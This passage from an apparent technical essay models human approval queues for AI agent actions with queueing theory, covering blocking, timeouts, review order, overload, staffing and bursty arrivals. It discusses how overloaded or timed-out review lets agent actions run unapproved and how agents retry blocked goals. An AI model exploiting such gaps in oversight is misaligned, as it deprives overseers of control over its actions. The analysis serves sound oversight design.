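| Never expire | 14 | 0.9% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Lapse at random, after 5 minutes on average | 5 | 2.4% | 16.4% | 81.3% |
| Lapse at random, after 5 minutes on average | 14 | 0.0% | 18.1% | 81.9% |
| Expire after exactly 5 minutes | 5 | 6.8% | 3.6% | 89.6% |
| Expire after exactly 5 minutes | 14 | 0.0% | 7.7% | 92.3% |

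With five places, more than four times as many actions expire under random time limits as under a fixed limit equal to their average. A team therefore needs to know the distribution of the limits to predict expiries. *Robust Queueing for Single-Server Queues with Abandonment* (2026) develops approximations for single-server queues in which both service times and these limits, called patience, can follow general distributions.

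Extra places do little once actions can expire, because most of the actions that a longer queue saves from blocking expire while waiting instead. A fixed timer is better than a short queue at getting actions reviewed promptly. Without a timer, at most 85.6% of actions start review within five minutes, whatever the number of places. With the timer and 14 places, 92.3% do. The timer does better because it removes only actions that have already waited too long, whereas a limit on places turns actions away before anyone knows how long they would wait.

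The settings also determine what happens to an expired action. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that without timeouts or a path to another reviewer, agents stall indefinitely when the reviewer is away. It recommends that the software escalate after a timeout or fall back to a safe default, typically blocking the operation.

HiveMQ, which makes messaging software for industrial equipment, has the opposite default. According to its guide *Set Human Oversight*, an agent that asks for approval waits five minutes and then, unless an operator has configured otherwise, acts as if a person had approved. The guide recommends rejection on timeout for high-impact actions such as stopping a production line. The timer runs until the person answers, so it can also cut off a review in progress. At the example's rates, with an unlimited queue and a reviewer who drops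 requests once they time out, about 10% of actions, or 40 a day, would go ahead without approval. That is slightly more than the 34 a day that a five-place queue would let through if actions that arrived when it was full ran unreviewed.

### The order of review

Changing the order in which the reviewer handles actions does not change the average wait, provided that actions don't expire and the reviewer doesn't choose them by how long they will take to review. The number of actions in the system stays the same, so by Little's law the average time they spend there does too.

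The order of review does change how much waiting times vary. Kingman proved that first come, first served gives the smallest variance, and *A Bound on the Variance of the Waiting Time* (2011) shows that last come, first served gives the largest. A reviewer who answers the newest notification first is using last come, first served, perhaps without meaning to. In the example, this keeps the average wait at 1.56 minutes but raises the standard deviation from 1.9 minutes to 3.2. Most actions get a quicker answer, but a few wait a long time. OpenClaw's *Approvals* describes a list of pending requests that shows each request's age and the time left before it expires, which makes forgotten requests easier to spot.

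Reviewing the most dangerous actions first shortens their wait but lengthens the wait for the rest. Suppose the software marks one action in ten as dangerous, and the reviewer finishes the current review before turning to a marked one. By Sztrik's formulas for an unlimited queue, marked actions then wait 52 seconds on average instead of 4 minutes, mostly for the current review to finish. The rest wait 4 minutes 21 seconds on average, so a dangerous action that the software fails to mark waits only 21 seconds longer on average than it would have without the marking.

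Moving dangerous actions to the front of a limited queue doesn't help those that arrive when it is full. The five-place queue still blocks 8.9% of dangerous actions, the same share as of harmless ones. To block fewer dangerous actions, the software would have to let them displace harmless ones that are waiting.

The case for reviewing dangerous actions first also depends on whether they can take effect without review. An action held at a gate does no harm while it waits. If the gate denies whatever times out, reviewing dangerous actions first mainly delays the harmless work behind them, and it may be better to start with the actions that hold up the most work. The case is much stronger where a timeout lets the action run, as under HiveMQ's default. It is also strong for the escalations that *SARC* triggers after an action has taken effect, because the reviewer has to act while the damage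 can still be undone.

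## Stability: what happens when actions outpace the reviewer

In the example, agents submit 48 actions an hour to a reviewer who can handle 60. If they submitted 120, the five-place queue would block half of them, and adding places would never bring that share below half. The queue would still be stable in the queueing-theory sense, so stability is no evidence that the review is adequate.

### Why an unlimited queue needs spare capacity

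With unlimited room, each state is still ρ times as likely as the one below it, but there is no last state. The shares of time can add up to 1 only if the relative weights have a finite sum:

$$1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\rho} \qquad (\rho < 1)$$

For ρ below 1 this gives $p_0 = 1-\rho$, and the queue reaches a steady state. For ρ of 1 or more the terms never shrink, so the sum is infinite and no long-run shares exist. At 120 actions an hour, the backlog grows by 60 an hour. By the end of an eight-hour day it holds about 480 actions, another full day's work.

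At exactly 60 actions an hour, the reviewer is fast enough on average but still falls behind, because they can't make up the time they lose whenever the list is empty. If the list starts empty, the average backlog grows with the square root of time, reaching about 24 actions after 8 working hours and 49 after 32.

*AI Space Physics* (2026), a proposal for governing institutions made up of AI systems, models the review backlog in steps. Each step adds the new items and subtracts the number that reviewers can handle, and the backlog never goes below zero. Under the proposal, a necessary condition for stability is that, on average, no more items arrive than reviewers can handle. If average arrivals exactly match that capacity, the backlog still grows slowly, as it does at 60 actions an hour, unless the same number of items arrives at every step.

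A limited queue has only K + 1 states, so its weights have a finite sum at any load. Zukerman notes in *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) that such a queue is therefore stable even when ρ exceeds 1. It stays stable because it turns away actions that arrive when it is full. A gate with a single place that receives 1,000 actions an hour is stable, but it blocks 94% of them.

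### Twice as many actions as the reviewer can handle

At 120 actions an hour, ρ is 2 and each state is twice as likely as the one below it. With five places, the six states have weights 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so the queue is full 32/63 of the time.

| K | Blocked | Reviews per hour | Mean response time | Submitted actions whose review starts within 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 40.0 | 1.0 min | 33.3% |
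| 2 | 57.1% | 51.4 | 1.7 min | 42.7% |
| 5 | 50.8% | 59.0 | 4.2 min | 40.6% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 60.0 | 9.0 min | 8.2% |
| 20 | 50.0% | 60.0 | 19.0 min | 0.01% |

Increasing the queue from 5 places to 20 adds less than one review an hour, because with 5 places the reviewer is already busy 98.4% of the time. It also makes accepted actions wait much longer. The queue is nearly always full or close to it, so a new action joins near the back, and each extra place adds about a minute to the response time. If a review is useful only when it starts within five minutes, almost all reviews in the 20-place queue start too late, even though the reviewer is almost never idle.

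Extra places help when an overload is short. If the system starts empty, five places take four minutes to fill on average, and 20 places take 19 minutes.

### The floor under blocking

In the long run, the queue accepts actions at the same rate as the reviewer completes them. The reviewer works for a share $1-p_0$ of the time, so

$$\lambda(1-p_K) = \mu(1-p_0)$$

Dividing by λ and rearranging gives

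$$p_K = 1 - \frac{1}{\rho} + \frac{p_0}{\rho} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1}{\rho}$$

The number of places affects blocking only through $p_0$, the fraction of time the reviewer is idle. When ρ exceeds 1, adding places drives $p_0$ towards zero, and blocking falls towards $1 - 1/\rho$ but never below it. At ρ = 2 this limit is 50%. With K = 5, blocking is 50.8%, and the extra 0.8 percentage points are half of the reviewer's 1.6% idle time.

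The floor does not depend on Poisson arrivals or exponential review times. A reviewer who completes at most 60 actions an hour can review no more than half of them when 120 arrive each hour, whatever their timing. Zukerman shows that when arrivals and reviews are both perfectly regular, blocking under overload is exactly the floor, (λ − μ)/λ. If some actions expire while waiting, the floor applies to blocked and expired actions together.

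When actions arrive 1.1 times as fast as the reviewer can handle them (ρ = 1.1), at least 9% go unreviewed. At ρ = 1.5, at least a third do. If the 720 approval requests in OpenAI's snapshot all reached one reviewer in a single hour, and each took a minute to review, the reviewer could handle at most 60 in that hour, leaving at least 660 (about 92%) unreviewed.

Only a lower load can lower the floor. The agents can submit less, more people can review, or each review can take less of a person's time. AI assistance is one way to shorten reviews, and Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, calculate how much of the work must go through it before an overloaded team can keep up. If a task takes $\tau_H$ of human time by hand and $\tau_A$ with assistance, and the team can supply $C$ of human time per hour, the assisted share $x$ must satisfy

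$$x > \frac{\lambda\tau_H - C}{\lambda(\tau_H - \tau_A)}$$

At 120 actions an hour, a reviewer who takes one minute per review by hand and 24 seconds with assistance must use assistance for more than 83% of reviews to keep up. If assistance only cuts a review to 30 seconds, even assisting every review leaves the reviewer with no spare time. The assisted time must include any rework that returns to the reviewer because of missed errors.

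### Service targets

Bartolucci and Vivo point out that stability depends only on the average load, but waiting time also depends on how much service times vary. A team can therefore pass the stability test and still make actions wait far too long. The team can avoid this by setting a service target, such as blocking no more than 1% of actions, and calculating how much load the reviewer can take while meeting it.

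For one reviewer with five places, setting $p_5 = 0.01$ and solving for ρ gives 0.448, or about 27 actions an hour. The reviewer is then idle 56% of the time.

| K | Most actions an hour with 1% blocked | Reviewer idle | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 90% | 0.1 min |
| 5 | 27 | 56% | 0.7 min |
| 10 | 43 | 29% | 2.1 min |
| 20 | 53 | 13% | 5.7 min |
| 100 | 60 | 1% | 49.5 min |

A target for blocking alone is easy to meet by allowing a longer queue. With 100 places, a reviewer can take 60 actions an hour and still meet the target, but the average action waits almost 50 minutes. A better target is the share of submitted actions whose review starts on time, which counts blocked and late actions equally as failures. If 95% of submitted actions must start review within five minutes, a reviewer with five places can take 32 actions an hour and is idle nearly half the time.

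That idle time lets a new action start promptly, though a manager may see it as waste. The reviewer can fill it with work that is easy to interrupt, but may need some of the time to rest.

Some teams cannot choose their load because a human must review certain actions. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, study a system that decides low-risk cases automatically and passes the rest to people. When the automated part becomes less reliable, more cases need a person. They average this compulsory workload over good and bad periods and compare it with the reviewers' total capacity. If the workload exceeds capacity, every policy either lets the queue grow without limit or breaks the safety rule by automating cases that people should review. Changing the escalation threshold cannot fix this, so the team has to add reviewers or cut demand.

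The theorem identifies hopeless cases, but a queue that passes its test can still block many actions. Suppose 40 actions an hour need review in quiet periods and 120 in busy periods, and busy periods take up a fifth of the time. The average is 56 an hour, just within one reviewer's capacity of 60. If the busy periods last for hours, a five-place queue still blocks about half of the actions that arrive during them, and about a quarter of all actions.

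### Adding reviewers

Let $a = \lambda/\mu$ be the number of reviewers the work would keep constantly busy. An unlimited queue with $m$ reviewers is stable if $a$ is less than $m$, as Fodor notes. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) uses the same condition to set the minimum number of doctors at $a$ rounded down, plus one. For the example's 48 actions an hour, the minimum is one reviewer, and with one reviewer the example's finite queue blocks 8.9% of actions.

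With two reviewers sharing the five places, actions leave at rate 2μ whenever at least two are in the system. The relative weights become

$$1,\quad a,\quad \frac{a^2}{2},\quad \frac{a^3}{4},\quad \frac{a^4}{8},\quad \frac{a^5}{16}$$

With $a = 0.8$ they add up to 2.320, and the last is 0.0205, so the queue blocks 0.9% of actions.

| Arrangement | Blocked | Mean wait | Each reviewer busy |
|---|---|---|---|
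| 48 an hour, one reviewer, 5 places | 8.9% | 1 min 34 s | 73% |
| 48 an hour, one reviewer, 14 places | 0.9% | 3 min 21 s | 79% |
| 48 an hour, two reviewers, 5 places | 0.9% | 10 s | 40% |
| 24 an hour, one reviewer, 5 places | 0.6% | 37 s | 40% |

Adding nine places in the queue reduces blocking as much as adding a second reviewer, but it doubles the wait. A second reviewer almost eliminates the wait but adds a salary.

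For a saturated queue, *SARC* favours the cheaper remedy of giving the agent's planner a summary of the rules, so that it proposes fewer actions that need escalation. It argues that halving the arrival rate this way helps more than adding operators. In the example, with 120 actions arriving an hour, halving the arrivals leaves 16.7% blocked and a wait of two minutes, while adding a second reviewer leaves 18.2% blocked and a wait of 40 seconds. Because blocking is similar and the wait is shorter with a second reviewer, the case for the planner rests on its lower cost.

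Reviewers should share one list. When 48 actions arrive an hour, two reviewers sharing a list of six places block 0.4% of them. If each has a separate list of three places and receives half the actions, they block 3.9%, because one reviewer can be idle while the other's list is full.

Larger teams can also work at a higher load. *Liability Sharing and Staffing* reports that, for teams of 6, 10 and 15 doctors, the chance of having to wait stays modest until the doctors are busy about 80% of the time, then rises steeply. At 80%, the standard formula for an unlimited queue gives a 32% chance of waiting with 15 reviewers, 52% with 6 and 80% with one. A rule of thumb for how busy a team should be is therefore unsafe for a lone reviewer. At 120 actions an hour, three reviewers sharing ten places would block 0.9% of actions and be busy about two thirds of the time.

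### Explicit limits on reviewer load

Two proposals from 2026 would make the reviewer's capacity part of the rules. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) deals with institutions such as patent offices, courts and journals, where generative AI makes it easy to submit more and longer documents. It proposes limiting the total time reviewers spend in each period, for example to 100 hours a week. Reviewers would carry unfinished work over to the next period instead of rushing it.

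The cap protects reviewers from overload, but the backlog can still grow unless the institution also limits what it admits. If demand grows by a fixed percentage each year and the cap stays the same, the share of work the institution can admit falls towards zero. The same limit applies in the queue model, where a reviewer can handle at most a share 1/ρ of the work. At least 1 − 1/ρ is therefore blocked, and this minimum increases as ρ rises.

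Hiring only delays the problem. If demand grows at a yearly rate $g$ and capacity starts out $s$ times as large as demand and then stays fixed, demand overtakes it after

$$t^* = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1+g)} \text{ years}$$

If the load grows 30% a year, doubling capacity delays overload by 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95% of the load delays it by 11.4 years. If the example's 48 actions an hour doubled every year instead, they would exceed one reviewer's capacity after about four months, and adding a second reviewer would delay overload by one year. After five years, agents would submit 1,536 actions an hour, and one reviewer could handle at most 3.9% of them.

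The argument carries over only partly to an approval gate. Naito restricts it to settings where anyone can submit, so the institution cannot control demand. A company that reviews its own agents decides how many to run. It can let their number grow faster than its number of reviewers, but it doesn't have to. An open-source project that receives code from strangers' agents is much closer to Naito's case.

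The other proposal is aimed at organisations that run agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, recommends setting a separate maximum load for each reviewer, risk level and time period. It also recommends that organisations track the queue's age, the approval rate, how long reviewers spend on each action, how often they overrule the agent, and how many planted errors they catch.

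The institute does not suggest a maximum load. The queueing model can give a limit for prompt review, such as 27 actions an hour for 1% blocking, but it doesn't measure how many actions a person can review well. The planted errors could help measure that. The institute recommends comparing what reviewers catch under the normal load with what they catch when given enough time. If they miss many more errors under the normal load, the limit is too high even if the queue is short.

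### What rationing costs

Limiting the example to 27 actions an hour reduces the number blocked from 4.3 an hour to about 0.3, but it also reduces the number reviewed from 43.7 to 26.7. If the gate refuses blocked actions and agents can carry on without them, the limit results in 17 fewer reviewed actions an hour in exchange for 4 fewer refusals.

Even when a single refusal ruins a whole task, the limit can reduce the number of tasks finished. Suppose each task needs ten approvals, each request has the same chance of meeting a full queue, and a full queue ends the task. Agents would finish about 2.8 tasks an hour without the limit and 2.5 with it. But without it they would also abandon more than four an hour, so whether the limit is worthwhile depends on how much harm a half-finished task does. The limit makes most sense where blocked actions run unreviewed, or where reviewers catch more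 when they have fewer actions to check.

If ten agents produce the 48 actions an hour, each submits one every 12.5 minutes on average. Reducing the total to 27 an hour means adding almost ten minutes to each agent's cycle or pausing five of the agents. A delay works only if the agent stops proposing actions while it waits, because otherwise a queue builds up somewhere else.

Rationing review by risk keeps more of the agents' work going but reduces safety. In Wang and Rachev's model, the best policy is to escalate only the riskier cases as the backlog grows, and to automate some that people would have reviewed if the queue were shorter. This allows more errors on medium-risk cases in exchange for faster review of the riskiest ones. It also depends on accurate risk scores, because dangerous actions with low scores are among those that people stop reviewing.

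Naito tries to avoid that dependence by rationing without judging content. The design scores submissions on features that software can count, such as pages and claims, and requires people who exceed the limits to spend time. In one version, they must wait at an office that checks their identity, for up to sixteen hours in Naito's example of a very complex submission. Naito does not recommend this version as it stands, because it most burdens people with disabilities, people in remote places and people on low incomes, while richer submitters can hire others to wait. In the median case of simulations with assumed growth rates, half of the demand in year ten still exceeds capacity under the full design, compared with 82% if the institution only adds reviewers.

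Without a limit on the queue, an overloaded reviewer still rations attention, but informally. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a reviewer who weighs the risk of an error against the delay to other tasks will check fewer items as the queue gets busier, and check the rest more briefly. An explicit limit at least leaves a record of which actions nobody reviewed.

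## Whether agent actions arrive as a Poisson stream

The blocking and waiting figures so far assume that actions arrive as a Poisson stream. This assumption can be badly wrong for a small team of agents. If five agents share a reviewer and each stops until it gets an answer, the M/M/1/K model can predict that a sixth of their actions arrive to a full queue when in fact none do. The model is nearly exact for hundreds of agents that rarely ask for review.

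### The conditions for a Poisson stream

The definition of a Poisson stream requires actions to arrive one at a time, at a constant average rate and independently of each other.

Agents can break the condition that actions arrive one at a time by proposing several tool calls in a single step, and their tool calls do cluster in practice. The arrival rate also varies over the day because people start and stop work. This variation is the easiest failure to fix, because an analyst can split the day into periods with a steady rate and apply the model to each, provided that each period is much longer than the few minutes the example's queue takes to settle.

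Independence is the hardest condition for agents to meet. *SMETRIC* (Wang, Lin et al., 2026) studied the requests that a commercial coding agent sent to its language models on two large clusters between 10:00 and 12:00 on 29 May 2026. The agent itself triggered most of the requests, sending each one as soon as it had the previous reply and the results of its tool calls. Human approval creates the same dependence, because a command waiting for approval returns no result, and an agent that needs that result has nothing more to submit. A few sessions resumed only hours later, which Wang and colleagues think was probably because a user had left the agent waiting for a response.

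### Many agents combined

The combined actions of many agents can form a Poisson stream even if no single agent's actions do. The Palm–Khintchine theorem applies to streams that are independent of one another, each with independent gaps between arrivals. If the number of streams grows while their total rate stays fixed, and each stream becomes so sparse that it is unlikely to contribute an arrival in a given short period, the combined stream approaches a Poisson stream.

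If 60 agents each submit an action exactly every 75 minutes, with starting times chosen at random, together they submit 48 an hour, or an average of four every five minutes. The chance that a five-minute period contains no action is 1.6%, close to the 1.8% for a Poisson stream, even though each agent submits at fixed intervals. Four agents that each submit an action exactly every five minutes also produce 48 an hour, but every five-minute period contains exactly four.

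Over long periods, the agents' actions do not resemble a Poisson stream. In any 75 minutes the 60 agents submit exactly 60 actions, whereas a Poisson count would vary by about eight either way. This difference hardly matters for a short queue, which depends mostly on arrivals in the last few minutes.

The condition that every stream be sparse fails if a few busy agents supply most of the requests. In the *SMETRIC* traces, a quarter of the sessions accounted for more than 80% of the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). If approval requests are as unevenly distributed, a pool of 60 agents may behave more like a pool of 15. Independence between agents can also fail, for example when an internal drive goes down and all the agents that use it look for a workaround at the same time.

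The Poisson assumption fits best when a reviewer handles escalations for a whole company and very rarely hears from any one agent. Because each agent makes requests so rarely, the time it spends stopped also has little effect on the arrival rate. An agent that runs for 75 minutes between requests and waits five minutes for each answer is stopped only 6% of the time.

### Agents that stop for an answer

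An agent that runs for only five minutes between requests is different, because it spends much of its cycle stopped. Queueing theory describes this case with finite-source models, in which only a source with no request pending can produce a new one. These models were first used for machines in a factory. A machine runs until it breaks down, then waits for the one repairman, and can't break down again until it has been repaired. *Finite-Source Queueing Systems and their Applications* (Sztrik, 2001) gives other examples, such as trains that bring coal to a single unloader and people at terminals who share one computer.

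Let $N$ agents share one reviewer. While an agent runs, it submits its next action at rate α, so an average run lasts 1/α. With $n$ actions in the system, $n$ agents have stopped and $N-n$ are running, so new actions arrive at rate $(N-n)\alpha$. The balance between neighbouring states is

$$(N-n)\,\alpha\,p_n = \mu\,p_{n+1}, \qquad n = 0, 1, \dots, N-1$$

Applying it repeatedly from $n=0$ gives

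$$p_n = \frac{N!}{(N-n)!}\left(\frac{\alpha}{\mu}\right)^{n} p_0$$

and $p_0$ follows, as before, from the fact that the shares add up to 1.

The response time comes from the agent's cycle. Each agent runs for 1/α on average, then spends the response time $W$ stopped, and gets one review per cycle. The agents together therefore receive $N/(1/\alpha + W)$ reviews per unit of time. The reviewer completes $\mu(1-p_0)$, and setting the two equal gives

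$$W = \frac{N}{\mu(1-p_0)} - \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

If five agents each run for five minutes on average before an action needs review, and a review takes the usual one minute, the ratio α/μ is 0.2. The relative weights of the six states, from zero to five actions waiting or under review, are 1, 1, 0.8, 0.48, 0.192 and 0.0384, which sum to 3.510. The reviewer is therefore free 28.5% of the time (1/3.510) and completes 42.9 reviews an hour. The mean response time is 5/0.715 − 5, or 2.0 minutes. The five-place queue is never full when an action arrives, as with any team of five or fewer agents.

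If five agents each submit an action every five minutes, an analyst who assumed a Poisson stream would use an arrival rate of 60 an hour, which gives ρ = 1. Under that assumption, there would be no steady state with unlimited room, and 16.7% of actions would be blocked with five places. If the software let blocked actions run, the analyst would expect ten an hour to run without review, when the true number is zero.

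Measuring the arrival rate from a log doesn't correct the error. The measured rate would be 42.9 actions an hour. At that rate the Poisson model gives 6.2% blocking with five places, or a response time of 3.5 minutes with unlimited room. Both figures are too high, because the model assumes that new actions keep arriving at the full rate even when most of the agents have stopped.

The PASTA property fails for the same reason. 40% of actions arrive when the reviewer is free, although the reviewer is free only 28.5% of the time. Sztrik shows in *Basic Queueing Theory* that when an action arrives, the system is, on average, in the same state as it would be if that action's agent did not exist and only the other $N-1$ agents used the reviewer.

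Adding agents eventually overloads the reviewer. In the table, every agent runs for five minutes on average between requests, and the finite-source columns assume that the queue has room for every agent.

| Agents | Actions an hour if agents never stopped | Blocked, Poisson model with K = 5 | Mean response, finite-source model | Share of time each agent is stopped, finite-source model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
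| 1 | 12 | 0.03% | 1.0 min | 16.7% |
| 5 | 60 | 16.7% | 2.0 min | 28.5% |
| 10 | 120 | 50.8% | 5.2 min | 50.9% |
| 20 | 240 | 75.0% | 15.0 min | 75.0% |

With 20 agents, the reviewer can handle only a quarter of the actions that the agents could submit if they never stopped. In the Poisson model, three quarters of the actions are refused. In the finite-source model, the reviewer gets to every action, but the agents are stopped for three quarters of the time. The lower bound of 1 − 1/ρ on the fraction of actions blocked becomes a lower bound on the fraction of time that agents are idle. Stopping the agents is safer than letting actions through, but the lost time would not show up in a count of blocked actions.

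Sztrik estimates where congestion sets in with the saturation number, 1 + μ/α, which is 6 here. If every run took exactly five minutes and every review exactly one, six agents could take turns without waiting. Well beyond six agents, each extra agent adds about one minute to everyone's response time.

The finite-source model also depends less on how run times are distributed. The cycle equation uses only averages, and *Stationary Single-Server Queuing Processes with a Finite Number of Sources* derives basic relations that depend only on the mean service time and the mean time a source spends between requests. Sztrik shows that when review times are exponential, all the probabilities $p_n$ also depend only on these means. The response time would still be 2.0 minutes if every agent ran for exactly five minutes, or if most runs took seconds and a few took an hour, with the same mean. The agents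 must still run independently of each other.

With one agent and one reviewer, there is no queue. The agent submits an action and waits for the review before continuing, so the response time is the one minute the review takes. An M/M/1 model with 12 arrivals an hour would wrongly add a 15-second wait behind other actions, because the agent never has more than one action pending. Much everyday use of a coding agent is like this, and any delay beyond the review itself comes from the person doing something else. If the agent divides its work among sub-agents, $N$ is the number of sub-agents that can have a request pending at once.

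### Fixed teams and incoming tasks

The same problem arises in testing web servers. Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter (2006), in *Open Versus Closed*, call a system closed if a new request comes only after an earlier one has finished, and open if requests arrive regardless. They compared the two on a web server, an online shop's database and a simulated auction site. They adjusted the pauses between requests in the closed version so that the server was equally busy in both. At high load, mean response times could be more than ten times as long in the open version. The gap in the five-agent example is smaller, 3.5 minutes against 2.0, because job lengths on those servers varied much more than exponential review times do.

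A closed system becomes more like an open one as it gains users, but Schroeder and colleagues found that this happens slowly. The table below shows this for the running example. The agents in each row would together submit 48 actions an hour if they never stopped. When a five-place queue refuses an action, the agent goes back to work and submits its next action after another run.

| Agents | Average run of each | Mean response, unlimited room | Blocked with K = 5 |
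|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.25 min | 1.8 min | 0% |
| 10 | 12.5 min | 2.2 min | 1.9% |
| 100 | 2 h 5 min | 4.0 min | 7.9% |
| 1,000 | 20 h 50 min | 4.8 min | 8.8% |
| Poisson stream | – | 5.0 min | 8.9% |

For ten agents, the simple formula overstates blocking more than fourfold. For a hundred it is close enough for most purposes.

Software can slow arrivals as the queue grows, even when agents don't stop on their own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, for example, recommends pausing some agents when the reviewer is overloaded. Suppose the example's agents keep working while they wait, but the software halves their rate whenever three or more actions are in the system. Blocking falls from 8.9% to 1.4%, and the agents submit 42 actions an hour instead of 48.

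Many deployments fall between a fixed team and a stream of unrelated actions. People hand out tasks at times of their own choosing, and the agent on each task makes several requests, waiting for each answer. Schroeder and colleagues call this arrangement partly open. As a rule of thumb, they treat it as open if a visit averages five requests or fewer, and as closed if it averages ten or more. The ten websites they examined averaged from 1.2 to 12.9 requests a visit, and of two sites for sporting events, one counted as open and the other as closed. By this rule, manual approval of every command would usually count as closed, since a long session can bring more than 50 prompts.

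That conclusion would often be wrong for a review queue, because the rule of thumb comes from servers with highly variable jobs. Jackson's theorem, a result about networks of queues, gives the same average wait as the M/M/1 model however many requests each task makes. It assumes that review times are exponential, that the list has unlimited room, and that tasks start in a Poisson stream at a rate that doesn't depend on the backlog. Suppose 4.8 tasks start every hour and each needs ten approvals on average. The mean wait is then 4 minutes, the same as for 48 unrelated actions an hour, even though every agent stops until each request is answered. When waits are long, tasks take longer to finish, so more agents have tasks in progress at once, and their requests make up for those the stopped agents aren't sending.

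The Poisson assumption is more plausible when the number of agents can grow while the reviewer is behind. A developer who keeps five sessions open, and starts a new one only when another ends, has a finite-source queue. A company that starts a new agent for every customer complaint has a queue much closer to an open one. Bartolucci and Vivo assume Poisson arrivals for most of *Queue & AI*, and their examples, such as support cases and insurance claims, come from outside. They note that Kingman's approximation, which allows for irregular gaps between arrivals, extends their results to bursty work. It does not fit the five-agent case, because it still assumes an arrival rate that does not fall as the queue grows.

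### What filtering does to the stream

Reviewers see only the actions that a filter passes to them. If the filter selected actions at random, the Poisson assumption would still hold. Suppose agents take 480 actions an hour in a Poisson stream, and the software sends each one to the reviewer with a probability of 10%, independently of everything else. The chance that a request reaches the reviewer in the next second is then a tenth of the chance that an agent acts, and it still does not depend on the past, so the reviewer gets a Poisson stream of 48 requests an hour.

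If the software selected actions rarely and at random, the selected actions would arrive as an approximately Poisson stream even if the original stream was not Poisson. For example, if actions came in clusters of ten and the software selected one in a thousand, fewer than 1% of the selected actions would share a cluster with another selected action.

Real filters select actions by content. The guard in *Oversight Has a Capacity* gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalates those that reach a threshold. An agent deploying a new version of a program may propose several high-scoring commands in a row, then none for an hour, and the filter passes the whole cluster to the reviewer. The threshold also sets the arrival rate. Raising it from 10 to 35 reduced the share of harmless actions escalated from 88% to 26% in a deliberately difficult test set. If a reviewer needs a minute for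 each escalated action, 100 such harmless actions an hour would produce an offered load of 1.47 at the lower threshold and 0.43 at the higher one.

Past decisions change the stream as well. A user who approves a command in Claude Code can click "don't ask again", which stops requests for similar commands, so a single review can remove many later arrivals. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either chosen this option for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks. In auto mode, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls in the session so far, so the same command may pass in one session and be blocked in another.

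The clearest case of selection by history is the rule that returns an agent to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Blocks are not independent, because an agent's next attempt after a refusal often serves the same goal. If they were independent, and each action had a 0.4% chance of being blocked (the rate for harmless actions in Anthropic's test), an agent would take 5,000 actions on average to reach twenty blocks, and three in a row would come about once in 16 million actions. If an attempt that followed a block had a 30% chance of being blocked too (an invented figure), three in a row would come about once in 2,800 actions.

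A session can therefore send its user no requests for hours and then, once the rule applies, send one for almost every command. If the agent works for a minute between commands and the reviewer takes a minute to answer each request, the session submits 30 requests an hour and takes up half of the reviewer's time. Among ten sessions in auto mode, most send no requests and the ones that start sending them are those in trouble, so the sessions can't be treated as ten sources with a steady rate. When Claude Code runs without a user interface, it has nobody to ask and ends the process instead, which removes that source of requests.

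### Which model fits which deployment

Some reviewers serve both kinds of source, for example occasional requests from many agents and constant requests from one. *A Queueing Model of Finite and Infinite Source Interaction* (Boxma, 1986) solves this case exactly for a queue with no length limit. If an agent that runs for five minutes between requests joins the example's 48 Poisson arrivals an hour, its actions take an average of 5 minutes to get an answer, and the average for all other actions rises from 5 minutes to 7.5. Treating the extra agent's six requests an hour as more Poisson arrivals would give an average of 10 minutes for all actions.

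| Deployment | Model to use |
|---|---|
| One agent that stops for each answer from its own user | No queue; the response time is the review time |
| A fixed team of agents that stop for each answer | Finite-source model |
| A hundred or more independent agents, each asking rarely | M/M/1/K |
| Each new task starts an agent, whatever the backlog | M/M/1 for waits with unlimited room; M/M/1/K as an approximation with a limit |
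| Many quiet agents and one busy one | Boxma's mixed model |
| Agents that submit several actions at once, or sessions that fall back to manual approval | None of these; replay the log in a simulation |

If it is unclear whether actions arrive as a Poisson stream, an analyst can use a log of requests to compare the share of actions that arrive while the reviewer is free with the share of time the reviewer is free. In a Poisson stream the two shares match. If the share of actions is clearly higher, the agents are probably pausing to wait for answers or submitting at regular intervals. If it is clearly lower, they are probably submitting in bursts.

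## Bursts of actions

Two streams of actions with the same average rate can load a reviewer very differently. If the example's 48 actions an hour arrive as a Poisson stream, the five-place queue blocks 8.9% of them. If they arrive four at a time, it blocks 29.6%. If they all arrive in long busy spells that fill a third of the day, it blocks about 59%.

### Measuring burstiness

One measure of burstiness uses the gaps $T$ between successive arrivals. The squared coefficient of variation is their variance divided by the square of their mean:

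$$c_a^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{E[T]^2}$$

The squared coefficient of variation of the gaps between actions, $c_a^2$, is their variance divided by the square of their mean. It is 0 when actions arrive at regular intervals and 1 in a Poisson stream. A value above 1 usually means clusters of actions separated by long gaps. Suppose actions arrive together in groups of four, and the gaps between groups are exponentially distributed with a mean of five minutes. Three in four gaps between actions are then zero, the mean gap is 1.25 minutes, the variance is 10.9 min², and $c_a^2$ is 7.

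The other measure uses counts. If $N(t)$ is the number of actions that arrive in a window of length $t$, the variance-to-mean ratio is

$$I(t) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(N(t))}{E[N(t)]}$$

The index of dispersion is the variance of the number of actions in a time window divided by the mean. In a Poisson stream it is 1 for every window length. In other streams it can change with the length of the window, and how it changes helps to identify the kind of burst. The table compares four streams that all average 48 actions an hour.

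| Stream | Ratio, 10-second windows | Ratio, 1-minute windows | Ratio, 1-hour windows | Blocked with K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 8.9% |
| Groups of four sent together | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 29.6% |
| Busy spells of 5 minutes at 144 an hour, then 10 minutes of silence, on average | 1.3 | 2.5 | 11.1 | 39.7% |
| 60 an hour all morning, 36 all afternoon | 1.0 | 1.05 | 4.0 | 11.6% |

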